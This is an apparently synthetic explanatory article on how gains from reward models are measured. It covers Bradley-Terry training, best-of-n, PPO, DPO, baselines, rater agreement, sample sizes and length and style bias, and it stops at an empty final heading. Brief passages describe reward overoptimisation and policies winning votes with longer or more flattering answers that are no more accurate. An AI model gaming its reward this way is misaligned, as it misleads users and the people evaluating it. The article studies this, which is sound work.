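# Performance gains from reward modelling: what studies report and how the gains are measured

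## What is a reward model, and what counts as a performance gain from one?

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score meant to reflect how good the answer is. Developers of language models use one to judge qualities that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a rule, such as the helpfulness of a reply or the faithfulness of a summary. Most people can read two summaries of the same text and say which is better. A reward model learns from thousands of such choices and can then score new answers far faster and more cheaply than human readers could.

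The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model, called the policy, to earn high scores from the reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies this way to summarise Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to general instructions, producing InstructGPT, a family of models built on OpenAI's GPT-3.

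Papers often report that a reward model "improves performance". This can refer to the performance of the reward model itself, of the answers it picks, or of a policy trained on its scores. The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline.

### Training on comparisons

Training a reward model usually starts from a language model that has already been trained to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Stiennon and colleagues added a new output layer to such a model so that it returned one number for a whole summary. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. To collect these preference pairs faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs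 into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They therefore put all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step.

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

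Only the gap between two answers' scores matters. It is the natural logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer. Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance.

The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

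loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))))

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point below. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, and the largest corrections come from pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves it unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions that differ only by such a shift as equivalent, since they imply the same preferences and the same best policy. A score of 3.2 therefore has no meaning on its own. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention at the average score of the human-written reference summaries.

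The simplest check on a trained reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the chosen answer higher. Random guessing would score 50%. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues reached 72.4% on the preferences of the labellers who had supplied their training data, and 69.6% on those of other labellers. The labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so a reward model could not realistically be expected to reach 100% on their preferences.

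### Putting the scores to use

**Best-of-n sampling** is the simplest use. The developer draws n answers from the policy, scores each one and keeps the highest. The policy's weights stay as they were, but the distribution of answers that users see has moved. Researchers measure the move by KL divergence: the average, over answers from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. For best-of-n the standard formula is

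KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking everything the policy might produce by score and writing u for an answer's position in that ranking, from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so its density is 1. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of the second density to the first, over best-of-n draws, gives the formula. The result is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 4.55 for n = 256, so sampling sixteen times as many answers, from 16 to 256, adds rather little movement.

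Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n grows, while the formula's value rises without limit. The formula is close when the policy is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in n draws, and loose when repeats are likely, as with the prompt "What is the capital of France?"

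Beirami and colleagues also show that, when the reward model itself is the judge, the selected answer beats a fresh draw from the policy at most n/(n+1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16. The bound holds because n of the n + 1 draws belong to the best-of-n side. A reward model that assigned scores at random could come just as close to it, so such a win rate is evidence of quality only if a different judge compares the answers.

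**PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy itself. The policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The cycle then repeats with new prompts. The quantity that PPO maximises is the score minus a penalty:

R = r(answer) − β · log(p(answer) / p₀(answer))

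Here p is the probability of the answer under the current policy, p₀ is its probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over answers, the second term is β times the KL divergence. With β at 0.05, an answer that has become a thousand times more likely loses about 0.35 points. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from producing only one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. Too weak a penalty can lead to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving.

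**DPO** (direct preference optimisation) does without a separate reward model in the training loop. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective as PPO, score minus KL penalty, and use the fact that its best solution has an exact form:

p(answer) = p₀(answer) · exp(r(answer)/β) / Z

Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. It is too expensive to compute, but solving the equation for the score gives r = β · log(p/p₀) + β · log Z, and in the Bradley-Terry formula, which needs only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, the Z terms cancel. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy's own probabilities:

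loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(g(chosen) − g(rejected))))), where g = β · log(p/p₀)

The developer can minimise this loss directly on preference pairs, without sampling during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as the advantages.

In the original DPO method, people label the pairs, but a reward model can do this instead. The developer draws several answers from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, marks the highest as chosen and the lowest as rejected, and runs DPO on these pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of online preference training among the current uses of reward models, along with filtering data for supervised fine-tuning.

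### Four levels of measurement

A developer who claims a gain from a reward model may have measured it at any of four levels. Measuring at some levels takes far more resources than at others, and a gain at one level may not appear at the next.

Accuracy, meaning agreement with labelled preferences, is the quickest measure to test, because the reward model only has to score an existing labelled test set. Malik and colleagues needed about eight minutes to run their benchmark on a typical reward model of 8 billion parameters, and half an hour for one of 70 billion. But accuracy is specific to the prompts and answers tested. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that in RLHF the reward model scores only the policy's own answers to the training prompts, and that benchmark accuracy can mislead when these differ from the benchmark's prompts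 and answers. Accuracy also counts a correct ordering by 0.01 points as much as one by 5, although training depends on the size of those gaps.

Measuring the quality of answers selected by best-of-n takes somewhat more work, because someone has to generate the candidates and then grade the winners by an independent standard. Malik and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, and had 113 reward models choose among them on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following. Every reward model chose from the same candidates, so they only had to be generated once. The choice of policy matters, because when the team tried stronger ones, so many of the 16 answers were already correct that good and bad reward models got similar results. The test also involves no training, so it doesn't measure what happens once a policy starts adapting to the scores.

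To find out whether a reward model leads to a better policy, a developer has to train a policy with it and test that policy, which takes much more compute than training the reward model. Each PPO run by Malik and colleagues used 16 GPUs for two days, or 768 GPU-hours, compared with 64 GPU-hours for one pass of training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They trained around 120 reward models of that size but did only 17 PPO runs. The result of a run depends on the whole recipe (reward model, starting policy, prompts, learning rate and penalty strength), so another recipe might reverse it. If the tests are automatic, they also don't show whether people would prefer the new policy.

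The most direct way to answer that last question is to have people judge the trained policy's outputs. This takes human labour as well as computing. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, screened and trained them, and supported them in a shared chat room. These labellers had not written the prompts, so, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, they may have misread what the user wanted. Labellers may also prefer an answer that is incorrect. The usual cheaper substitute for human judgement is an automated judge, a language model prompted to compare answers.

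### The choice of baseline

A gain is a difference between two scores, so it depends on the comparison model as much as on the reward model. The PPO experiments of Malik and colleagues illustrate this directly because they score several baselines on the same scale, the average over nine automatic tests. Their best PPO policy scored 60.7.

| Baseline | Score | Lead of the best PPO policy | What the lead measures |
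|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (the starting policy) | 54.1 | 6.6 | Preference training on top of imitation |
| DPO on the same preference data | 60.3 | 0.4 | A separate reward model with PPO, in place of DPO |
| PPO with a weak reward model | 56.4 | 4.3 | A better reward model |
| PPO with a very bad reward model | 38.0 | 22.7 | A better reward model, against an extreme rival |

The lead over DPO is doubtful because it comes from the best of nine runs with sound reward models, and the researchers reported each run's best checkpoint over a range of settings. The nine runs scored between 59.5 and 60.7, with an average of about 60.1, slightly below DPO. On this evidence, using a separate reward model gave no measurable gain over DPO trained on the same pairs, though both methods clearly beat supervised fine-tuning.

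Only a comparison with a weaker reward model isolates the effect of reward model quality, and only if the rest of the recipe stays fixed. The weaker model must also be one that someone would plausibly use. The very bad reward model in the table does not meet this condition, because the researchers deliberately trained it on flipped preferences. It left the policy 16 points below its starting score.

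An easier baseline to beat is the untrained policy, the model before any fine-tuning. A lead over it includes the gain from training on example answers as well as any gain from the reward model, and part of the lead may vanish with a better prompt. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time once GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used reward model scores to choose both their final supervised models and the prompt for GPT-3, so the reward model influenced these baselines too and, if anything, made them harder to beat.

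### From rating points to win rates

Some gains come in rating points. Arena, a website on which visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models, ranks models on the scale of the Elo system from chess. A lead of d points converts to an expected win rate as follows:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again in other units, with about 174 rating points to one point of reward gap.

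| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A ten-point Elo lead means roughly three more wins than losses per hundred votes, but it can move a model several places up a crowded leaderboard. InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of about 300 points.

The conversion can also be used to estimate win rates between models that have not been compared directly. In the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with a reward model to the reference summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times its size to the reference summaries 43% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the smaller model should then win about 67% of direct comparisons between the two. This estimate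 holds only to the extent that a single number per model captures what people prefer. If the smaller model's strengths were exactly where the reference summaries were weak, a direct comparison could give a quite different result.

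## What did people prefer when models were trained with a reward model?

The early case for reward modelling rests largely on four papers published between 2017 and 2022. In all four, people supplied the training data by choosing between outputs or ranking them. In the three papers on language models, people also judged the results, and they preferred the policies trained with a reward model, often by a wide margin. How much of that margin is due to the reward model depends on what each team compared those policies with.

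### Learning a game from human choices

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents on seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks without letting them see the score. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip that showed the better behaviour. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used its predictions to train the agent. Each robot task took 700 comparisons and each game took 5,500. An average comparison took three to five seconds, so each task needed between half an hour and five hours of human work.

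These tasks all have a built-in score, so the researchers could evaluate the agents without asking for anyone's opinion, and they reported scores rather than win rates. The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score. The team also trained agents on synthetic comparisons, in which a program always chose the clip with the higher score. The gap between these agents and the baseline measures how much performance is lost by learning from comparisons instead of scores. The gap between agents trained on human comparisons and those trained on synthetic ones measures how much is lost to human error and inconsistency.

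On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched the baseline, and agents trained on 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than it. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task.

Results on the games were more mixed. The agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the driving game Enduro, it beat the baseline. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes a car, so it learns little from the game's own score, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

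Each result with human comparisons comes from a single training run, whereas the other curves average three or five runs, so some of the differences between results with human and synthetic comparisons may be due to chance. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no built-in score, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. They made these comparisons themselves and published videos of the outcome, which demonstrate the method but don't test it independently.

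### From game scores to votes on text

Summaries and conversations have no built-in score, so the later studies had to ask people about the results as well.

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They hired labellers through a freelancing platform and two labelling services, trained them, and dismissed those who performed worst. Before comparing two summaries, a labeller wrote down what each one seemed to mean without having seen the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. Labellers preferred the summaries of the larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, to those written by the posts' own authors about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length. On a separate seven-point scale, 45% of this policy's summaries received the top mark for overall quality, compared with 20% for a supervised model of the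 same size and 23% for the summaries by the posts' authors.

Ouyang and colleagues moved from one task to the whole range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. About 57% of these requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. The test set contained 3,196 prompts, all from customers whose prompts were not used in training. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to the supervised baseline, a much more demanding comparison, 73.4% of the time. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

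The team told the labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different preference from the one the team used to test the policy.

Prompts written for InstructGPT models may also have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. To check, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers submitted to GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

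Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic studied conversation in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn. For helpfulness, they asked for assistance with any text-based task and chose the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which then counted as the rejected one. The final dataset had about 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

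Bai and colleagues started from a "context-distilled" model, trained to behave as if its prompt already contained sample conversations with a good assistant. This is closer to GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt than to a supervised baseline trained on human-written example answers, which they did not have. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with a reward model, and the team reported the results as Elo ratings.

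The team also paid professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant. Crowdworkers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 50 rating points. Bai and colleagues caution that this result does not necessarily represent performance on real-world tasks, and that nobody was trying to make the model fail.

### Which part of the training earned the wins

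A win rate over supervised fine-tuning reflects several differences in training. In the InstructGPT study, the supervised model learned from example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The final policy started from such a model and was then trained using rankings of answers to another 33,000 prompts, a reward model fitted to those rankings, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without labels. It also used about twelve times as much computing power as the supervised stage. The 73.4% win rate measures the combined effect of these additions.

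A fairer baseline would be a supervised model trained on extra example answers that took as much human time to produce as the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this, but their comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and they judged it prohibitively expensive to spend as much time on high-quality example summaries. The study therefore does not show how much of the gain a larger supervised dataset would have produced. PPO and DPO nearly tied in the experiments by Malik and colleagues described above, which also suggests that much of the gain may come from the preference data rather than from a separate reward model.

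Other comparisons in these papers hold more of the recipe fixed.

- **Fine-tuning on other instructions.** Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, using about a million examples from each. InstructGPT won 78% of comparisons with the FLAN model and 79% with the T0 model. A large volume of instruction data was evidently not enough on its own. But the public collections consist mostly of tasks with easily checked answers, such as classification, and customers mostly wanted something else. The result therefore says as much about the choice of prompts as about the reward model.

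- **A different scoring rule.** Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to select summaries either by reward model score or by ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. As n grew, human preference for the ROUGE selections peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level. Best-of-n involves no reinforcement learning, so this comparison credits the reward model itself, although ROUGE is a fairly weak opponent. It agreed with labellers on only about 57% of pairs from the supervised models, and on about 50%, no better than chance, once both summaries came from a policy trained on human feedback.

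- **Different comparisons, same quantity.** Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on equal numbers of helpfulness comparisons, about 44,000 each, and then a policy on each reward model with identical settings. One dataset contained only replies from the context-distilled model. The other was an even mixture that also included replies selected by best-of-n and replies from policies already trained with a reward model. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

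Of the three experiments, the last gives the best evidence that a reward model trained on better data leads to a better policy, because neither the amount of data nor the training settings can explain the result. It does not completely isolate the effect of the reward model, however. Each policy trained partly on the prompts from its own dataset, so the prompts differed. Bai and colleagues also point out that the crowdworkers had probably improved by the time they labelled the newer replies.

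The newer replies plausibly helped because a reward model trained only on mediocre answers has little basis for ranking the good ones that a policy produces later in training. Christiano and colleagues had seen an extreme version of this problem in the game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

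The questions people are asked also shape the policy. Bai and colleagues trained some policies only on helpfulness comparisons and others on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. People found it far easier to provoke harmful replies from the helpful-only policies, while the policies trained on both were much less harmful and still very helpful. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up study at Anthropic, cites this result and trains new policies of both kinds for comparison.

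### Raters and texts from outside the training data

Raters might prefer a policy only because it has learned the tastes of the people who labelled its training data. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers who had produced none of that data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers. But the new labellers came from the same vendors, so the test covers other contractors doing the same job, not the wider public. Bai and colleagues had their models rated by crowdworkers from the pool that had supplied the training comparisons. At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

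About two thirds of the Reddit posts used by Stiennon and colleagues were about relationships, so they tested their policies on different material by having them summarise CNN and Daily Mail news articles without further training. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the news summary | Average overall rating |
|---|---|
| Supervised model trained on Reddit (6.7 billion parameters) | 4.41 |
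| Policy trained on Reddit with a reward model (6.7 billion) | 5.25 |
| Supervised model trained on news (6.7 billion) | 5.40 |
| Reference summary | 5.54 |
| T5, another supervised model trained on news | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 |

The policy trained with a reward model still clearly beat the supervised model trained on the same Reddit posts, and it came close to both a model trained on news and the human-written references. The comparison with the references is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because labellers preferred the article's first three sentences to them. The researchers looked at 20 articles on which the references had lost most heavily. In 13 cases the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article. This is probably because the news sites wrote the references as highlights to accompany a headline,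 not as stand-alone summaries.

### How often raters agree

People often disagree about which of two answers is better. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with each other on 72% of training pairs, nearly the same rate as in the InstructGPT study. A second group of InstructGPT labellers agreed 77.3% of the time. In the study by Bai and colleagues, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 sampled pairs; the crowdworkers had not been selected for agreement.

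Agreement depends on how close the two answers are. In the summarisation study it ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient labellers compared two summaries from the same policy, to about 85%, when the most proficient ones compared a supervised model's summary with a reference. Reward models are also less accurate when the answers are close. Bai and colleagues' final reward model reached 74% accuracy on replies from the original model, 70% on replies selected by best-of-n and 67% on replies from trained policies.

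Disagreement among raters limits the accuracy that a reward model can reach on their labels. Suppose that a share p of raters would choose the more popular answer in a pair. Two raters picked at random agree if both choose it or both choose the other one:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The best possible reward model always scores the more popular answer higher, so it matches a random rater's label with probability p, the share of raters who prefer that answer. If p is the same for every pair, an agreement rate of 72.6% between raters implies that p is about 0.84, so the highest possible accuracy is about 84%.

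The limit is lower if the disagreement is concentrated in certain pairs. If raters are unanimous on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the other 55%, they again agree about 72.6% of the time. But any prediction on the evenly split pairs is right only half the time, so no reward model can exceed 72.6% across all pairs. Other patterns of disagreement give a limit between 72.6% and 84%. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues, at 72.4%, might therefore have been at their limit or might have been able to improve by another eleven points.

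A check by Stiennon and colleagues suggests that the real limit lies well above the agreement rate. When they replaced a single label with the majority vote of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. The rate would have stayed at 72% if all the disagreement had come from evenly split pairs, because a majority vote on those pairs is as unpredictable as a single label. It would have risen to about 78% if raters had been divided to the same degree on every pair and the researchers judged much as the labellers did. Much of the disagreement therefore looks like noise in individual judgements, which more labels per pair can average out. Most teams still collect one label per pair, because a fixed budget then covers more pairs.

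Christiano and colleagues built human error into the reward model by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. The predicted probability of a choice therefore never exceeds 95%, however large the gap in scores.

Noise in raters' judgements also pulls win rates towards 50%. Suppose a policy gives the better answer on 80% of prompts and raters recognise the better answer 84% of the time. The policy then wins 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.16, or about 70%, of the votes. More careful raters would give the same policy a higher win rate, which is another reason not to compare win rates across studies.

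### How many comparisons a preference test needs

Chance also adds error. Even if two policies are equally good, 100 votes will split 55 to 45 or more unevenly over a third of the time. A team that wants to detect a real difference has to decide in advance how many votes to collect.

The usual convention accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none and demands an 80% chance (the "power" of the test) of detecting a difference that exists. For a true win rate of 55%, the number of comparisons required is

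n = ((1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.55 · 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The square roots measure how much a single vote varies at win rates of 50% and 55%, and 0.05 is the difference to be detected. Because the formula squares that difference, halving it roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

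| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

The large wins in the InstructGPT study pass this test easily. Ouyang and colleagues report win rates of 85% over GPT-3, plus or minus 3 points, and 73.4% over the supervised baseline, plus or minus 2 points. If these margins are 95% confidence intervals, like the error bars in the paper's charts, they correspond to roughly 550 and 1,900 independent comparisons. The 57% win rate over professional writers is closer to even, and reliably detecting a lead of that size takes about 400 comparisons.

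These numbers hold only if every comparison is independent. Ten votes on one prompt carry less information than ten votes on ten prompts, because a prompt that suits one policy will shift all ten votes towards it. With ten votes per prompt and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number of comparisons needed rises from 780 to about 2,200. The same problem arises when a few people cast most of the votes, or when one person votes several times within a single conversation, as in the tests by Bai and colleagues.

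### Human and automated judges since 2022

Human evaluation takes a great deal of time once a team has more than a few policies to compare. Malik and colleagues had 17 PPO policies. Testing each against a common baseline, with enough votes to detect a 55% win rate, would have taken more than 13,000 human comparisons, or over 440 hours at two minutes each. They ranked the policies by automatic tests instead.

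Other researchers have handed the raters' task to an automated judge. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) adapted its judge's prompt for summaries from earlier work by Stiennon and colleagues. With another prompt, the judge predicts which of two answers to a Reddit question readers are more likely to upvote, and with a third, it gives a yes or no on whether a single reply is harmful. The result is an estimate of what people would prefer, and its value depends on how well the judge predicts their preferences.

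Automated judges have replaced human raters in some research, but people still vote on models at Arena. In one experiment, when the site was called Chatbot Arena, they compared policies trained with nine different reward models. Arena's ordinary rankings, however, are weak evidence about reward modelling in the models of 2025 and 2026, because two models on the leaderboard usually differ in size, training data and much else. The controlled comparisons of 2020 to 2022 could partly isolate the reward model's effect.

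## Does winning preference comparisons mean that the answers are better?

A win rate shows how often raters chose a policy's answers, but not why. If raters tend to pick the longer or more flattering answer, a policy can raise its win rate by writing longer or more flattering answers that are no more accurate or useful. A reward model trained on those raters' choices will push the policy toward such answers.

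### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

Training with a reward model usually makes answers longer. Singhal and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement this added length explains in *A Long Way to Go*. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference pairs. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes on the technical forum Stack Exchange determined the better answer. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair, with instructions that made one worse. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

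To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the team sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. Differences in length can explain very little of a gain within a band. On WebGPT, the gain within bands was only 2% of the total gain in reward. That estimate is unreliable because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths, but the share was still only 15% in a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers shorter.

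The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that only counts tokens:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target length was fixed for each dataset, between 120 and 250 tokens. An automated judge compared each policy's answers with those of the supervised model that the policy had started from.

| Dataset | Share of reward gain within length bands | Win rate, learned reward model | Win rate, length formula | Win rate, longest of 8 supervised answers |
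|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The formula did about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets. With 500 test prompts per dataset, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

The judge's preference for long answers does not fully explain this. On WebGPT, the length formula led to answers that averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight supervised answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive padding would have been very unlikely under the starting policy, so the penalty may have pushed the policy to lengthen its answers with fuller descriptions. Without the penalty, the formula's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Some of the extra length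 may therefore have improved the answers, but the learned reward models added no measurable gain over the length formula.

The preference data only mildly favoured long answers. Always choosing the longer answer would match the label on 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. Yet the reward models' scores correlated with answer length at between 0.55 and 0.72. On most pairs, the two answers' scores were close. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, even when it was the rejected one. Length seems to have been an easy pattern to learn from data in which other patterns were hard to find.

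Singhal and colleagues also balanced the preference data by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it had learned little besides length. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, but the policy trained with the balanced reward model won 57% of comparisons with the standard PPO policy, and its answers were little more than half as long. Preference data can evidently contain a useful signal apart from length.

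These models were small and trained on noisy public data. Stiennon and colleagues used trained labellers in their summarisation study, and correcting for length removed only about a quarter of the larger policy's lead over the human-written summaries.

### Correcting for length and style

AlpacaEval is an automated test with 805 instructions. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo compares each of a model's answers with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that simply asking a model to be more concise or more detailed can change its win rate. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

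Their correction fits a regression to the judge's choices:

P(judge prefers the model's answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q + l + d)))

Here q is the overall gap in quality between the model and the baseline, l depends on the difference in length between the two answers, and d accounts for instructions that suit one model better than the other. The length term levels off when the difference is large. Setting l to zero gives an estimate of the win rate for answers of equal length.

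With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same prompts. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although this improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Open models trained with RLHF fell the most in the rankings, while an older version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose 20 places.

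For some models, the correction removes much less of the spread in win rates between prompts. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 won between 9.2% and 24.4% of comparisons before the correction, depending on the prompt, and between 18.2% and 30.3% after it, so the spread shrank only from 15 points to 12. Part of the remaining spread may be a real difference in quality, since a very concise answer can leave out something the user needed.

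*Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, applies a similar correction to human votes. Its regression includes four features of style: length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, the next largest. If each feature is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models, equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points. An answer one standard deviation ahead in lists wins less than 51%.

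The correction changed the order in the middle of the leaderboard more than at the top. Grok-2 mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT stayed first. LMArena's later *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the correction to cover the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer.

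These corrections can also remove too much. As LMSYS acknowledge, a model that explains its reasoning may write answers that are longer and more often correct. The regression then attributes some of the effect of quality to length. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that changes length while holding content fixed.

Whether to correct for style depends on what the answers are for. LMSYS point out that people care about how an answer is written as well as what it contains, and a clear layout does help readers. The quality of a slogan or a speech is mostly a matter of what its intended audience prefers, so preference is a reasonable target in itself. For a medical dose or a computer program, preference is only indirect evidence of quality, because a rater can prefer a wrong answer.

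### Validating automated judges

The most direct way to validate an automated judge is to have it label pairs that people have already labelled and count how often its labels match theirs. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on preference training, describes AlpacaEval as validated against 20,000 human annotations. The natural comparison is how often people agree with each other, which ranged from about 63% to 77% in the studies of the previous section. A judge that matches individual people at that rate predicts a person's choice about as well as another person would.

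The other common check compares whole rankings, as with the correlation of 0.98 between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. This test is much easier because the models on AlpacaEval's leaderboard range from winning under 3% of comparisons to winning 50%. A judge can rank these models correctly and still be unable to tell apart two policies that differ only in their reward model. Chatbot Arena is also imperfect as a standard because its voters favour long answers too. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard" and note that its users may focus on surface features over factual accuracy.

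Automated judges have biases besides length. A judge may favour whichever answer it reads first, or second. AlpacaEval randomises the order, so neither model gains from its position, but verdicts based on position become random and pull win rates towards 50%. If a judge decides by position alone on 20% of prompts, a policy that would otherwise win 70% of comparisons will win about 66%. A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. AlpacaEval bases both its judge and its baseline on GPT-4 Turbo, so this bias would help the baseline, and neither random order nor the length correction would remove it. Repeating the comparison with a judge from another developer would partly check for this bias.

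High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that an automated judge rewards accuracy. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) compared automated judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation. This is compatible with the close match to Chatbot Arena if the voters also put style above substance. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers, and report a worrying bias in the ratings of answers with factual errors. Comparing automated judges with people will not reveal mistakes that both make.

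### When people approve wrong answers

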